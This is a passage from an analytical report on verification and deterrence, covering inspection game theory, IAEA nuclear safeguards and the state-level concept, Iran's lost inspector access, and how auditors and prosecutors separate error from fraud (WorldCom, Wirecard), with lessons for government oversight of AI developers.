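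The announcement works only if people believe it. When every firm complies, inspections find nothing, and a regulator under pressure to save money will want to stop them. Writing the inspection rate into law would make the inspections harder to abandon. The law should set an ongoing probability of inspection rather than an annual quota, because in von Stengel's model the firm starts violating as soon as the inspector has used up its visits.

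### Unknown gains, uncertain punishment and false alarms

An overseer rarely knows what a developer would gain by cheating. If G in the earlier example were $1 billion instead of $100 million, a $1 billion penalty would require a detection probability above 0.5, more than five times as high as before. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies delete people's data from their models, assumes that the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics, perhaps from an official register. That may be realistic for some technical facts, but no register lists how much a company would pay to launch before its rivals.

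Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a treaty in which one partner doesn't know whether the other is a "complier" that would obey anyway, a "violator" that would cheat regardless, or a "deterrable" that obeys only under threat of detection. The best detection threshold depends on how likely each type is, and in some cases it is best not to verify at all. The deterrence condition is useful only for deterrables, so an overseer that applies it to everyone assumes everyone is deterrable.

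Punishment is also less certain than the condition assumes. Suppose a detected violation leads to punishment only with probability s, because the evidence may fail in court, and an unpunished firm keeps its gain. The detection probability must then exceed G/(s(G + F)) to deter the firm. With G at $100 million, F at $1 billion and s at one half, the threshold doubles from about 9% to 18%. If s falls below about 9%, even certain detection does not deter the firm, and spending on lawyers could do more than spending on inspectors.

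The simplest models also leave out false alarms, in which inspectors accuse an honest firm. Avenhaus shows that false alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest firm faces a false alarm with probability a, at a cost of C, the threshold becomes (G + aC)/(G + F). Suppose one inspection in ten wrongly delays a launch, costing the firm $500 million. With the $1 billion penalty, the required detection probability rises from about 9% to 14%.

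Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied false alarms in surprise visits to nuclear plants and concluded that planners can ignore them because they barely affect the best timing of visits. This conclusion depends on false alarms being rare or easy to resolve, which may not be true in tests of AI models. If a re-run wrongly flags 1% of correct records, an overseer that checks 58 of them has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that checks 950 in search of a single lie should expect nine or ten.

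Making the test less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more fabrications through. Better calibration can sometimes avoid that trade-off. In Alimoğlu's experiment, replacing a fixed alarm threshold with one adjusted to each run raised detection from 2 to 19 of 29 fabrications without rejecting any honest result.

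## Do nuclear safeguards scale with the material or with the state?

Nuclear regulators plan for two kinds of adversary, a thief who wants to steal material from an owner trying to protect it, and a government that owns the material and may be lying about its use. They set the level of protection against thieves almost entirely by the material. The IAEA at first based its inspections of governments mostly on the material too, but since the 1990s it has increasingly adjusted them to the state as well.

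### Protecting material from thieves

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has long sorted bomb-usable material into three categories by type and amount. A site is in Category I if it holds at least 2 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing at least 5 kg of uranium-235. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. Category II begins at about 500 g of plutonium or 1 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and Category III at about 15 g of either. Uranium enriched to less than 10%, which includes most power-station fuel, never rises above Category III, however much a site holds.

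The operator of a Category I site must be able to stop the attackers in the NRC's design basis threat for theft. The NRC publicly describes them as well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and equipped with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, possibly with help from an insider. It keeps details such as their number secret. The NRC defines these attackers in advance, and the material on site determines which operators must plan for them. An operator therefore can't avoid the requirement by arguing that no such group has ever shown interest in its site.

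Even so, the right level of protection for a given material depends on who might take it. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but it is so radioactive that anyone standing next to it without shielding could receive a fatal dose within hours. The NRC therefore relaxes its anti-theft rules for material this radioactive. The IAEA can't do the same, because a government can build a shielded plant and extract the plutonium by remote control.

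### How much a state would need

The IAEA measures a state's nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need much less. The NRC's Category I starts at a quarter of the IAEA's figure for plutonium and a fifth of its figure for uranium-235, which makes sense if a gang could combine material from several thefts.

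The IAEA also estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Material with a short conversion time needs more frequent checks. The detection deadlines in the table come from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a reply to member states that had asked how the agency plans inspections.

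| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Deadline for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

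The deadlines are a compromise. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly check could have bomb parts well before the next one.

The IAEA also chooses how likely an inspection should be to detect a diversion, with standard probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. It uses higher probabilities for material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Inspectors then use sampling formulas to work out how many containers to check. When the IAEA set its deadlines, it assumed that any state might have the equipment to process what it diverted. Under these rules alone, inspectors would treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in Norway the same as 25 kg in Iran.

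### What each state has agreed to

What the inspectors may look at depends on the state's agreement with the IAEA. There are three kinds.

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires one from every member that isn't a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and 182 were in force in 2024. Under these agreements, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared work at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

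India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Their item-specific agreements cover only listed items, such as a particular reactor and its fuel. The IAEA checks that nobody uses these items for weapons, but has no mandate to find out what else each country is doing.

The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements. Each offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects some to inspect.

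A state with any of these agreements can choose to add an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and requires the state to tell them about its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, its relevant research even where no nuclear material is involved, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The IAEA was already supposed to verify that states with comprehensive agreements had declared everything, and the protocol gives it better means of doing so without changing what those agreements cover.

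The type of safeguards agreement differs by state, but it doesn't show how honest a state is. A country with a comprehensive agreement has promised more than India has, so the IAEA has more to check there.

### Why inspectors began to look for undeclared programmes

Inspection effort used to depend on how much nuclear material a state declared. In the 1980s a large share of it went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had big nuclear industries and were unlikely to be hiding bomb programmes. Iraq had little declared material and so received few inspections. Inspectors accounted for the declared material at its Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret bomb programme in other buildings on the site.

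North Korea's concealment came to light differently, through analysis of samples from its plant. In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 g of plutonium on one occasion, but IAEA scientists concluded from the samples that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and North Korea refused. So inspectors can sometimes find omissions in a declaration by checking whether its parts agree with each other and with physical traces.

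According to its timeline, the IAEA changed its methods after these discoveries. In 1993 its board called it essential to verify that North Korea's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1995 the board set the same aim for comprehensive agreements in general, and the agency wrote its first evaluation of a state as a whole. The board approved the model additional protocol in 1997. In 1999 the IAEA was first able to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion".

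### The state-level concept

The IAEA looks at a country as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. Its older rules, the Safeguards Criteria, listed what inspectors should do at each type of facility, and the IAEA admits that its inspectors came to focus on completing the list rather than on its purpose. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA starts by asking how a particular state could get material for a bomb.

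The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to decide what to look for in each state. Suppose a state has declared a plant that processes uranium and a small research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. The IAEA then sets an objective of detecting each step: the missing uranium, the workshop, the misuse of the reactor and the extraction. It gives an objective higher priority if it appears on several paths or is close to weapons-usable material. Where possible, it identifies more than one way to meet each objective so that it can compare costs.

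The resulting plan also depends on six facts about the state, which the IAEA calls state-specific factors. It describes the list as exhaustive.

| Factor | Examples of what the IAEA considers |
|---|---|
| Agreement and latest conclusion | Which agreement is in force, and whether the state has received the broader conclusion |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, stocks, research, and the ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants |
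| The state's own accounting system | Whether a national authority carries out inspections with its own equipment |
| Measures that the IAEA can use there | Whether remote monitoring or unannounced inspections are practicable |
| Cooperation | Complete and punctual reports, access to sites, answers to questions, visas for inspectors |
| The IAEA's experience there | Unresolved anomalies, late shipment of samples, power cuts, local security |

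Only the last two come close to an adversary class, and even they describe what happened, not why. An unexplained discrepancy and an unreliable power supply both count as experience because both leave inspectors with less evidence.

The IAEA insists that path analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. This works in a search for secret weapons programmes because the IAEA takes the possibility of deception for granted. It considers every technically plausible path in Luxembourg, just as it does in Iran. In the terms used for AI developers, every state with a comprehensive agreement starts in the class that might be lying.

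Once a state has an additional protocol and has received the broader conclusion, the IAEA can inspect its declared facilities less often and less intensively, because the agency has already looked for the hidden plants that a diversion would need. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, counted 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024, 71 of them under this lighter regime. The IAEA reviews the conclusion every year, so a state can lose it.

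An AI overseer could follow the same order, first checking a developer thoroughly for undisclosed models and only then reducing routine checks. Starting with light checks because a developer seems honest would repeat the mistake inspectors made in Iraq, where clean results at declared facilities gave them no information about the rest of the country.

### The charge of bias

Russia objected strongly to the state-level concept in 2012. Its diplomats argued that the IAEA's staff were replacing uniform rules with their own opinions of states, and that rival governments could influence those opinions by supplying intelligence. Other member states also wanted to know what the agency was planning. In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference asked for an explanation. The report that followed a year later prompted so many questions that the agency held six technical meetings with member states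 in 2014 and then issued its supplementary document.

In that document the IAEA replied that the six factors were factual and excluded political considerations. It said it would apply the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement, have a committee review each new plan, and consult the state concerned. Most of its information would still come from states and its own inspections, and it would check anything other governments supplied. It also said that the concept gave it no new legal rights, and that it wasn't trying to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

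This reply answers only part of the objection. Records show whether a state issued visas on time, but somebody still has to decide how many late visas justify an extra inspection. The IAEA keeps its plans for individual states internal, so other governments can't easily check whether similar states receive similar treatment. But an agency that refused all outside information would depend on what states chose to show it, which is how Iraq's programme went unnoticed. Checking outside information before acting on it seems a better safeguard against bias than ignoring it.

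The concept still has supporters. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) backed it as a way to make inspections more efficient and effective, but asked for more information about how the IAEA was developing it.

An AI overseer that classified developers would face the same charge from any company it classed as evasive. The IAEA's experience suggests that the overseer should publish a closed list of factors in advance and choose ones the company could verify or dispute, such as missed deadlines, refused access and unexplained discrepancies. The list should exclude competitors' opinions of whether a company is trustworthy.

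### What the inspections conclude

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

For many states, the IAEA's conclusions cover only declared nuclear material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. Of these, 75 received the broader conclusion, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, the IAEA vouched only for declared material because it was still looking into whether anything was undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

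The IAEA reached no conclusion for 15 states. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use the original small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection provisions. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. The original version shows the risk of exempting small players, because inspectors couldn't confirm that a state still qualified as small.

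The results for 2025 are similar. The European Union reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion and that evaluation continued for 63 others. More than two decades after the IAEA began drawing broader conclusions, nearly half the states that have accepted the strongest inspections haven't received one. Establishing that nothing is missing takes a long time even when a government cooperates, so the lack of a conclusion doesn't mean the IAEA suspects a state.

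### The states that choose what to show

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have far more weapons material than all other countries combined, yet inspectors see very little of it. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA, out of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where it carried out checks worldwide. The five states' agreements also let them withdraw material from safeguards, so the IAEA concluded for 2024 that the material at these facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow.

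According to the IAEA, the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition doesn't depend on how much material the state has now or on its record of honesty.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. Safeguards verify a promise not to build nuclear weapons, and these five states made no such promise, so inspecting all their reactors would cost a lot and prove little. Limited access is still of some use, because the IAEA uses information from nuclear-weapon states with additional protocols to strengthen its conclusions about other countries. For example, a record of equipment sold by one state can expose a purchase that another state failed to declare.

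But the defence works only because the treaty was meant to stop weapons spreading to more countries. An AI overseer wants to know whether the most capable developers' safety claims are true, and an arrangement like the voluntary offer would exempt exactly those developers. Governments with leading AI companies would have an incentive to ask for one. If an AI agreement let a developer choose which data centres inspectors could visit, the inspectors could get honest results from those data centres and still learn almost nothing about the others.

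### Iran after the inspectors left

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a legal right to inspect all of the country's nuclear material. Events since 2021 show that this right is of little use unless the state cooperates.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how the agency lost access in Iran. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its additional protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that made its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with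 the agency.

The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Newsday reported that by February 2026 Iran had let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. They never got into the bombed sites. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspections continued only at the Bushehr power plant, which is of little use for making a bomb because its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

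The most important material is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. The IAEA estimates that the stock was 440.9 kg when the bombing began, and its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. The full 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they hadn't seen it for 17 months.

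Inspectors couldn't simply resume where they left off. They normally rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched a container since they last measured it, an unbroken record they call continuity of knowledge. Once it breaks, they have to find and measure the material again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of this stock for a year and a half.

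The IAEA is left with old data and views from outside. In satellite images, it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused the agency's request to visit. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the first inspection was due on the day the bombing started. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The United States is offering informants up to $20 million for information about the programme.

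Iran's refusal doesn't prove that it is building a bomb. Iran told the IAEA that it couldn't discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, and it worries about who might obtain the inspectors' information. A government with nothing to hide could have the same fears. Even Iran's proven breaches don't establish what it plans to do. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* treated the IAEA's findings on undeclared activities as serious, but not as evidence of whether Iran intends to develop nuclear weapons.

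The IAEA can know that it lacks evidence without judging a state's motives. According to the European Union, the agency couldn't give Ukraine the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. Nobody was accusing Ukraine of deception. Likewise, an AI overseer shouldn't have to decide that a developer is lying before it can report that it can't verify the developer's claims.

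### What changes with software

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI overseers lack, which is that material doesn't multiply when somebody takes it. For each site they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 515 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be a measurement error or dust in the pipes, but inspectors have a discrepancy to investigate. But if an employee copies a model's weights onto a disk, the original stays in place and the developer's inventory still balances. An overseer could count a company's declared models every day without noticing that one had been copied.

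Proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips because chips are easier to count than models. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to recommend films, whereas plutonium production leaves traces in a reactor's fuel.

AI has no agreed significant quantity either. Experts can argue about whether a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium or 4 kg, but the answer depends on physics and changes little. The computing power needed to train a model with a given dangerous ability falls as methods improve, so a threshold that was sensible when lawmakers chose it may soon be too high. Lawmakers would also have to agree on which abilities count as dangerous, since a model that helps with cyberattacks may be useless for making a biological weapon.

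Conversion time also differs. A government that diverts spent fuel still needs months to make a bomb, and the IAEA sets its detection deadlines so that other countries have some chance to react. Somebody with a copy of a finished model and enough chips can start using it the same day, so an overseer that wants a warning has to look for earlier steps.

Acquisition path analysis could help with that, since it requires neither a significant quantity nor a judgement about the developer's motives. One path to a dangerous undisclosed model might be to buy chips through a subsidiary, train the model at an unlisted data centre and test it in secret. An overseer could look for the purchase, the data centre and the staff who ran the tests. Another path is to remove the safeguards from a model the developer has already declared. This takes far fewer chips and less time, so it could easily go unnoticed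 among the company's ordinary computing, and an overseer would need a way to detect it other than counting hardware.

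## How do auditors and prosecutors tell error from fraud?

The IAEA can report what it failed to verify without deciding why, but in financial law the reason matters. A company that publishes a false profit figure by mistake has to correct it, while executives who publish the same figure to deceive investors may go to prison. Auditors look for figures that are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to an investor, and prosecutors have to prove what the people responsible for those figures knew.

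### Intent in an audit

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years.

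The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, distinguishes fraud from error mainly by whether the underlying act was intentional. Auditors don't decide whether anyone has committed fraud in the legal sense. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose rules many other countries use, makes the same distinction in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

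The PCAOB and the IAASB both ask auditors for reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level. A forged invoice can look just like a genuine one, and the PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. An auditor can do everything properly and still believe a false story if several employees, or an employee and a customer, agree on it. Both warn that procedures that find errors may not find fraud. The IAASB adds that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can override the controls meant to stop everyone else.

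Warning signs are ambiguous too. A contract may be missing because someone hid it or just misfiled it. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors not to assume that a client is either honest or dishonest, whatever their past experience with that client.

The IAASB's rules make auditors plan for an evasive firm on two points. Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, since executives are most tempted to inflate that figure. They must also test for interference by management in every audit, however honest the managers seem.

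### What auditors do about suspected fraud

The tests for management interference begin with journal entries, the individual changes that staff make to a company's books. Auditors look for entries made at the end of the period, in round numbers, with little explanation, or from the account of someone who doesn't normally make them. They also compare last year's estimates with what happened, and ask what business purpose any unusual deals served. In 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors found that managers had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as equipment purchases, which greatly inflated the company's reported profits.

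When auditors suspect something specific, they can change when and where they look. The PCAOB suggests arriving unannounced to count cash or stock, or counting the stock at every warehouse on the same day so nobody can move it between them. An auditor might also open boxes, check that a stack of goods isn't hollow, or test the purity of a liquid.

Auditors can also ask an outsider for a confirmation, which is a written reply such as a bank's statement of how much money a company has on deposit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor must choose what to confirm, send the request directly to the outsider and receive the reply directly. For cash that someone else holds, the auditor must either get a confirmation from a knowledgeable outside source or look at that source's own records. A form that leaves the balance blank may produce better evidence than one that states the balance and asks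 the bank to agree, though fewer recipients reply.

These rules tightened an older standard that auditors often broke. In a notice about the change, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, mentioned enforcement cases against auditors who had failed to keep control of their confirmations.

An arithmetic mistake in one invoice gives an auditor little reason to doubt the others. But if a manager forged the invoice, everything else that manager supplied becomes doubtful, perhaps including evidence from previous years, and the IAASB requires auditors to reassess it. Auditors who still can't tell whether the accounts are materially false must consider how that affects their published opinion, and in exceptional cases they may resign. They may also have a legal duty to tell the authorities.

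### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Courts distinguish three states of mind behind a false statement. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care. A reckless person departs so far from ordinary care that they either know of the danger of misleading people or could hardly miss it. An intentional deceiver knows the statement is false and wants others to rely on it.

The SEC can win some civil cases by proving negligence. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, it has to prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Criminal prosecutors must prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt.

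The Supreme Court considered the difference between error and fraud in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Investors had sued the auditors of a Chicago brokerage whose president stole their money. He had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, and the investors argued that competent auditors would have discovered this and investigated. The court held that carelessness alone did not make the auditors liable for damages under Rule 10b-5.

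The SEC's civil penalties depend on the violator's state of mind and on harm. The table gives the maximum penalty per violation that Congress set in 1990. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled these amounts.

| Tier | Conduct | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation, including a careless one | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Second | Fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement | $50,000 | $250,000 |
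| Third | Second-tier conduct that also caused substantial losses to others, or a significant risk of them | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The SEC's maximum penalty for a company is five times as large if the violation involved recklessness or fraud, and it doubles again if the violation also caused serious harm. Harm alone doesn't raise the penalty tier, so a careless violation stays in the lowest tier even if it ruins thousands of investors. But in court, the SEC can instead seek a penalty as large as the violator's gain, whatever the tier.

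People rarely write down that they intend to deceive. Prosecutors usually infer intent from conduct that is hard to explain as a mistake, such as forging a document, or from the testimony of insiders who cooperate in return for a lighter sentence. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, said he hadn't known about the false entries, but his finance chief testified that he had. The judge told the jury it could treat Ebbers as having known if he had deliberately avoided confirming what he suspected. The jury convicted him in 2005, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. The finance chief received five years.

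### What a firm must show afterwards

Companies can also earn lighter treatment by cooperating. In a 2001 report, the SEC said it would consider whether a company had policed itself, reported the problem, repaired the damage and helped investigators. The Justice Department's Criminal Division made a firmer promise in a policy it revised in May 2025. If a company reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the causes, the division will not prosecute unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime.

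A company that wants this credit has to volunteer the facts about who did what, including facts prosecutors didn't know to ask for, and show that its new controls work.

Sometimes the authorities want an outsider, called a monitor, to check whether a company is keeping its promises. The monitor works inside the company for months or years, at the company's expense, and reports the findings. In July 2002 a judge appointed Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, as WorldCom's monitor. He later made 78 recommendations for running the company, which it agreed to adopt. More often, prosecutors negotiate a monitor as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file charges but drop them after a few years if the company complies.

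Boeing negotiated such an agreement without a monitor. In January 2021 it settled a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, whose two crashes had killed 346 people. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't helped with it, so they let Boeing report on its own compliance for three years. In effect, they treated the two pilots as evasive and the rest of the company as no worse than negligent. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme, a finding Boeing disputed.

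A monitor might have noticed sooner, but the company usually proposes the candidates and pays the monitor, and outsiders rarely see the findings. In 2017 a US appeals court kept secret a report by the monitor of HSBC, a bank that had settled charges over its failure to prevent money laundering.

### How frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits only 2%. More than half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about a quarter of all the frauds, roughly 12 times as many as external audits did.

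In the United States and Canada, 74% of the victim organisations had an external audit of their financial statements, but external audits first detected just 2% of the cases there.

This comparison is a little unfair to auditors. The survey covers people who defraud their own employers, and the median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter in the accounts of a large company. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that external auditors mainly look for. Those cases lasted a median of 24 months before anyone detected them, twice the median for all frauds.

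Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channels may explain the difference, but organisations that set them up are probably also more careful in other ways.

A survey of detected frauds can't show how many go undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had reason to examine these companies more closely than usual.

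Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed everything at the former Andersen clients, the probability of detection in normal conditions is

detection probability = (share of other companies exposed) / (share of former Andersen clients exposed)

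The measures best suited to this method were accounting restatements and securities fraud that auditors had helped to expose. The former Andersen clients were about three times as likely to have their misconduct exposed on these measures, so the detection probability is about one in three (95% confidence interval 24–45%). In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by one third gives an estimate of about 10% for all companies committing it, whether or not they were exposed.

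The first assumption looks reasonable, since Andersen's clients showed no more signs of fraud than other companies before the scandal, and the two groups had similar exposure rates again in 2004–2006. The second is doubtful, but if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is even lower than one in three. A more serious problem is that the study can't prove intent. The securities cases ended in settlements rather than verdicts, so Dyck and colleagues call them alleged fraud. Some may have been honest mistakes.

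With a detection probability of one third, the condition used for inspections implies that a calculating firm would comply only if, when caught, it stood to lose its gain and pay a penalty of more than twice that gain. An SEC penalty equal to the gain would be only half of what is needed. Private lawsuits, lost customers and the threat of prison may provide the rest of the deterrent.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

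Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24.6 billion when it joined Germany's main share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). Much of its reported profit came from partner companies in Asia, and it said trustees held the resulting cash in bank accounts there. Its auditor, EY, approved its accounts for years.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's money, to confirm the balances directly. Instead it had accepted documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the balances were so large that any auditor would have picked them, and the records EY checked were false.

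Journalists became suspicious before the auditor did. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began publishing allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded in February by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, whom it suspected of manipulating the share price.

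BaFin asked a small private-sector panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, but the panel hadn't finished when the company collapsed. BaFin itself supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group, because it had classed the parent company as a technology firm rather than a financial one.

There was some reason to suspect the critics, because short sellers make money when bad news lowers a share price. The PCAOB also warns auditors that people who allege fraud may be mistaken or have motives of their own. But a critic with a motive can still be right, and in this case a letter to the banks could have settled the question.

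Wirecard hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. The Irish Times (2022) reported that Wirecard's former head of accounting had admitted forging documents that KPMG requested, though he denied any part in the wider fraud. In April 2020 KPMG said it could not verify that the cash existed.

By then Wirecard claimed the money was in the Philippines, at BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). When EY contacted the banks, they replied that they couldn't match the account numbers to any account, according to a Wirecard statement reported in Philstar (2020). BPI told EY that a certificate for more than €800 million was "bogus", according to Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO* (2020). On 18 June EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts. Four days later the company conceded that the €1.9 billion probably didn't exist (Malay Mail, 2020), and within the week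 it filed for insolvency.

The false certificates carried the names of some real bank employees. Accountancy Age's *EY’s Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020) reported that a BPI assistant manager's signature appeared on some of the documents, and that BDO had accused one of its own marketing officers of forging a certificate. One dishonest employee can produce a convincing letter, but it is much harder to arrange for a bank's head office to give a false answer when an auditor calls.

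Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020. In 2023 Germany's audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies as new audit clients.

### What carries over to AI

An AI overseer could adopt several of the auditors' habits now. In every inspection, it could look for test scores changed shortly before a release decision and tests dropped from the plan. It could presume a risk of deception in whichever result determines whether a model may launch, as auditors presume a risk of fraud in revenue. It could also ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer rented, with neither the question nor the answer passing through the developer.

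The law on deliberate ignorance is also useful. If a developer suspects that its model could help someone build a weapon and cancels the test that would show it, the developer can truthfully report that it has found no evidence of danger. A rule that punished only false statements would miss this, but the judge's instruction in the Ebbers trial would cover it.

Accountants have detailed, shared rules for what counts as revenue or cash, so an auditor can often establish that a figure is wrong before anyone asks why. AI developers have no such rules for measuring safety, and two competent teams can test the same model with different prompts and get different scores. A dishonest developer can therefore pass off a manipulated score as a difference in method, and an honest developer may struggle to prove that its score wasn't manipulated.

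An auditor can check a company's reported bank balance against the records of the bank, which has no reason to exaggerate it. When a developer tests its own model for help with biological weapons, nobody else has a record of the result. Chip suppliers and electricity companies can confirm what the developer bought, but not what the model did. An overseer that wants a second record has to create one, for example by having an outside laboratory run the test and keep its own copy of the results. Someone would also need to check the laboratory, and AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect their work.

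Courts have had about a century to work out what careful accounting looks like, but they have decided very little about AI safety tests, so a developer that skips a test can argue that nobody had established that a careful firm would run it. Regulators could weaken that excuse by publishing minimum procedures and requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the firm followed them. A firm that skipped a step and signed anyway would find it harder to claim that it hadn't known what was expected.

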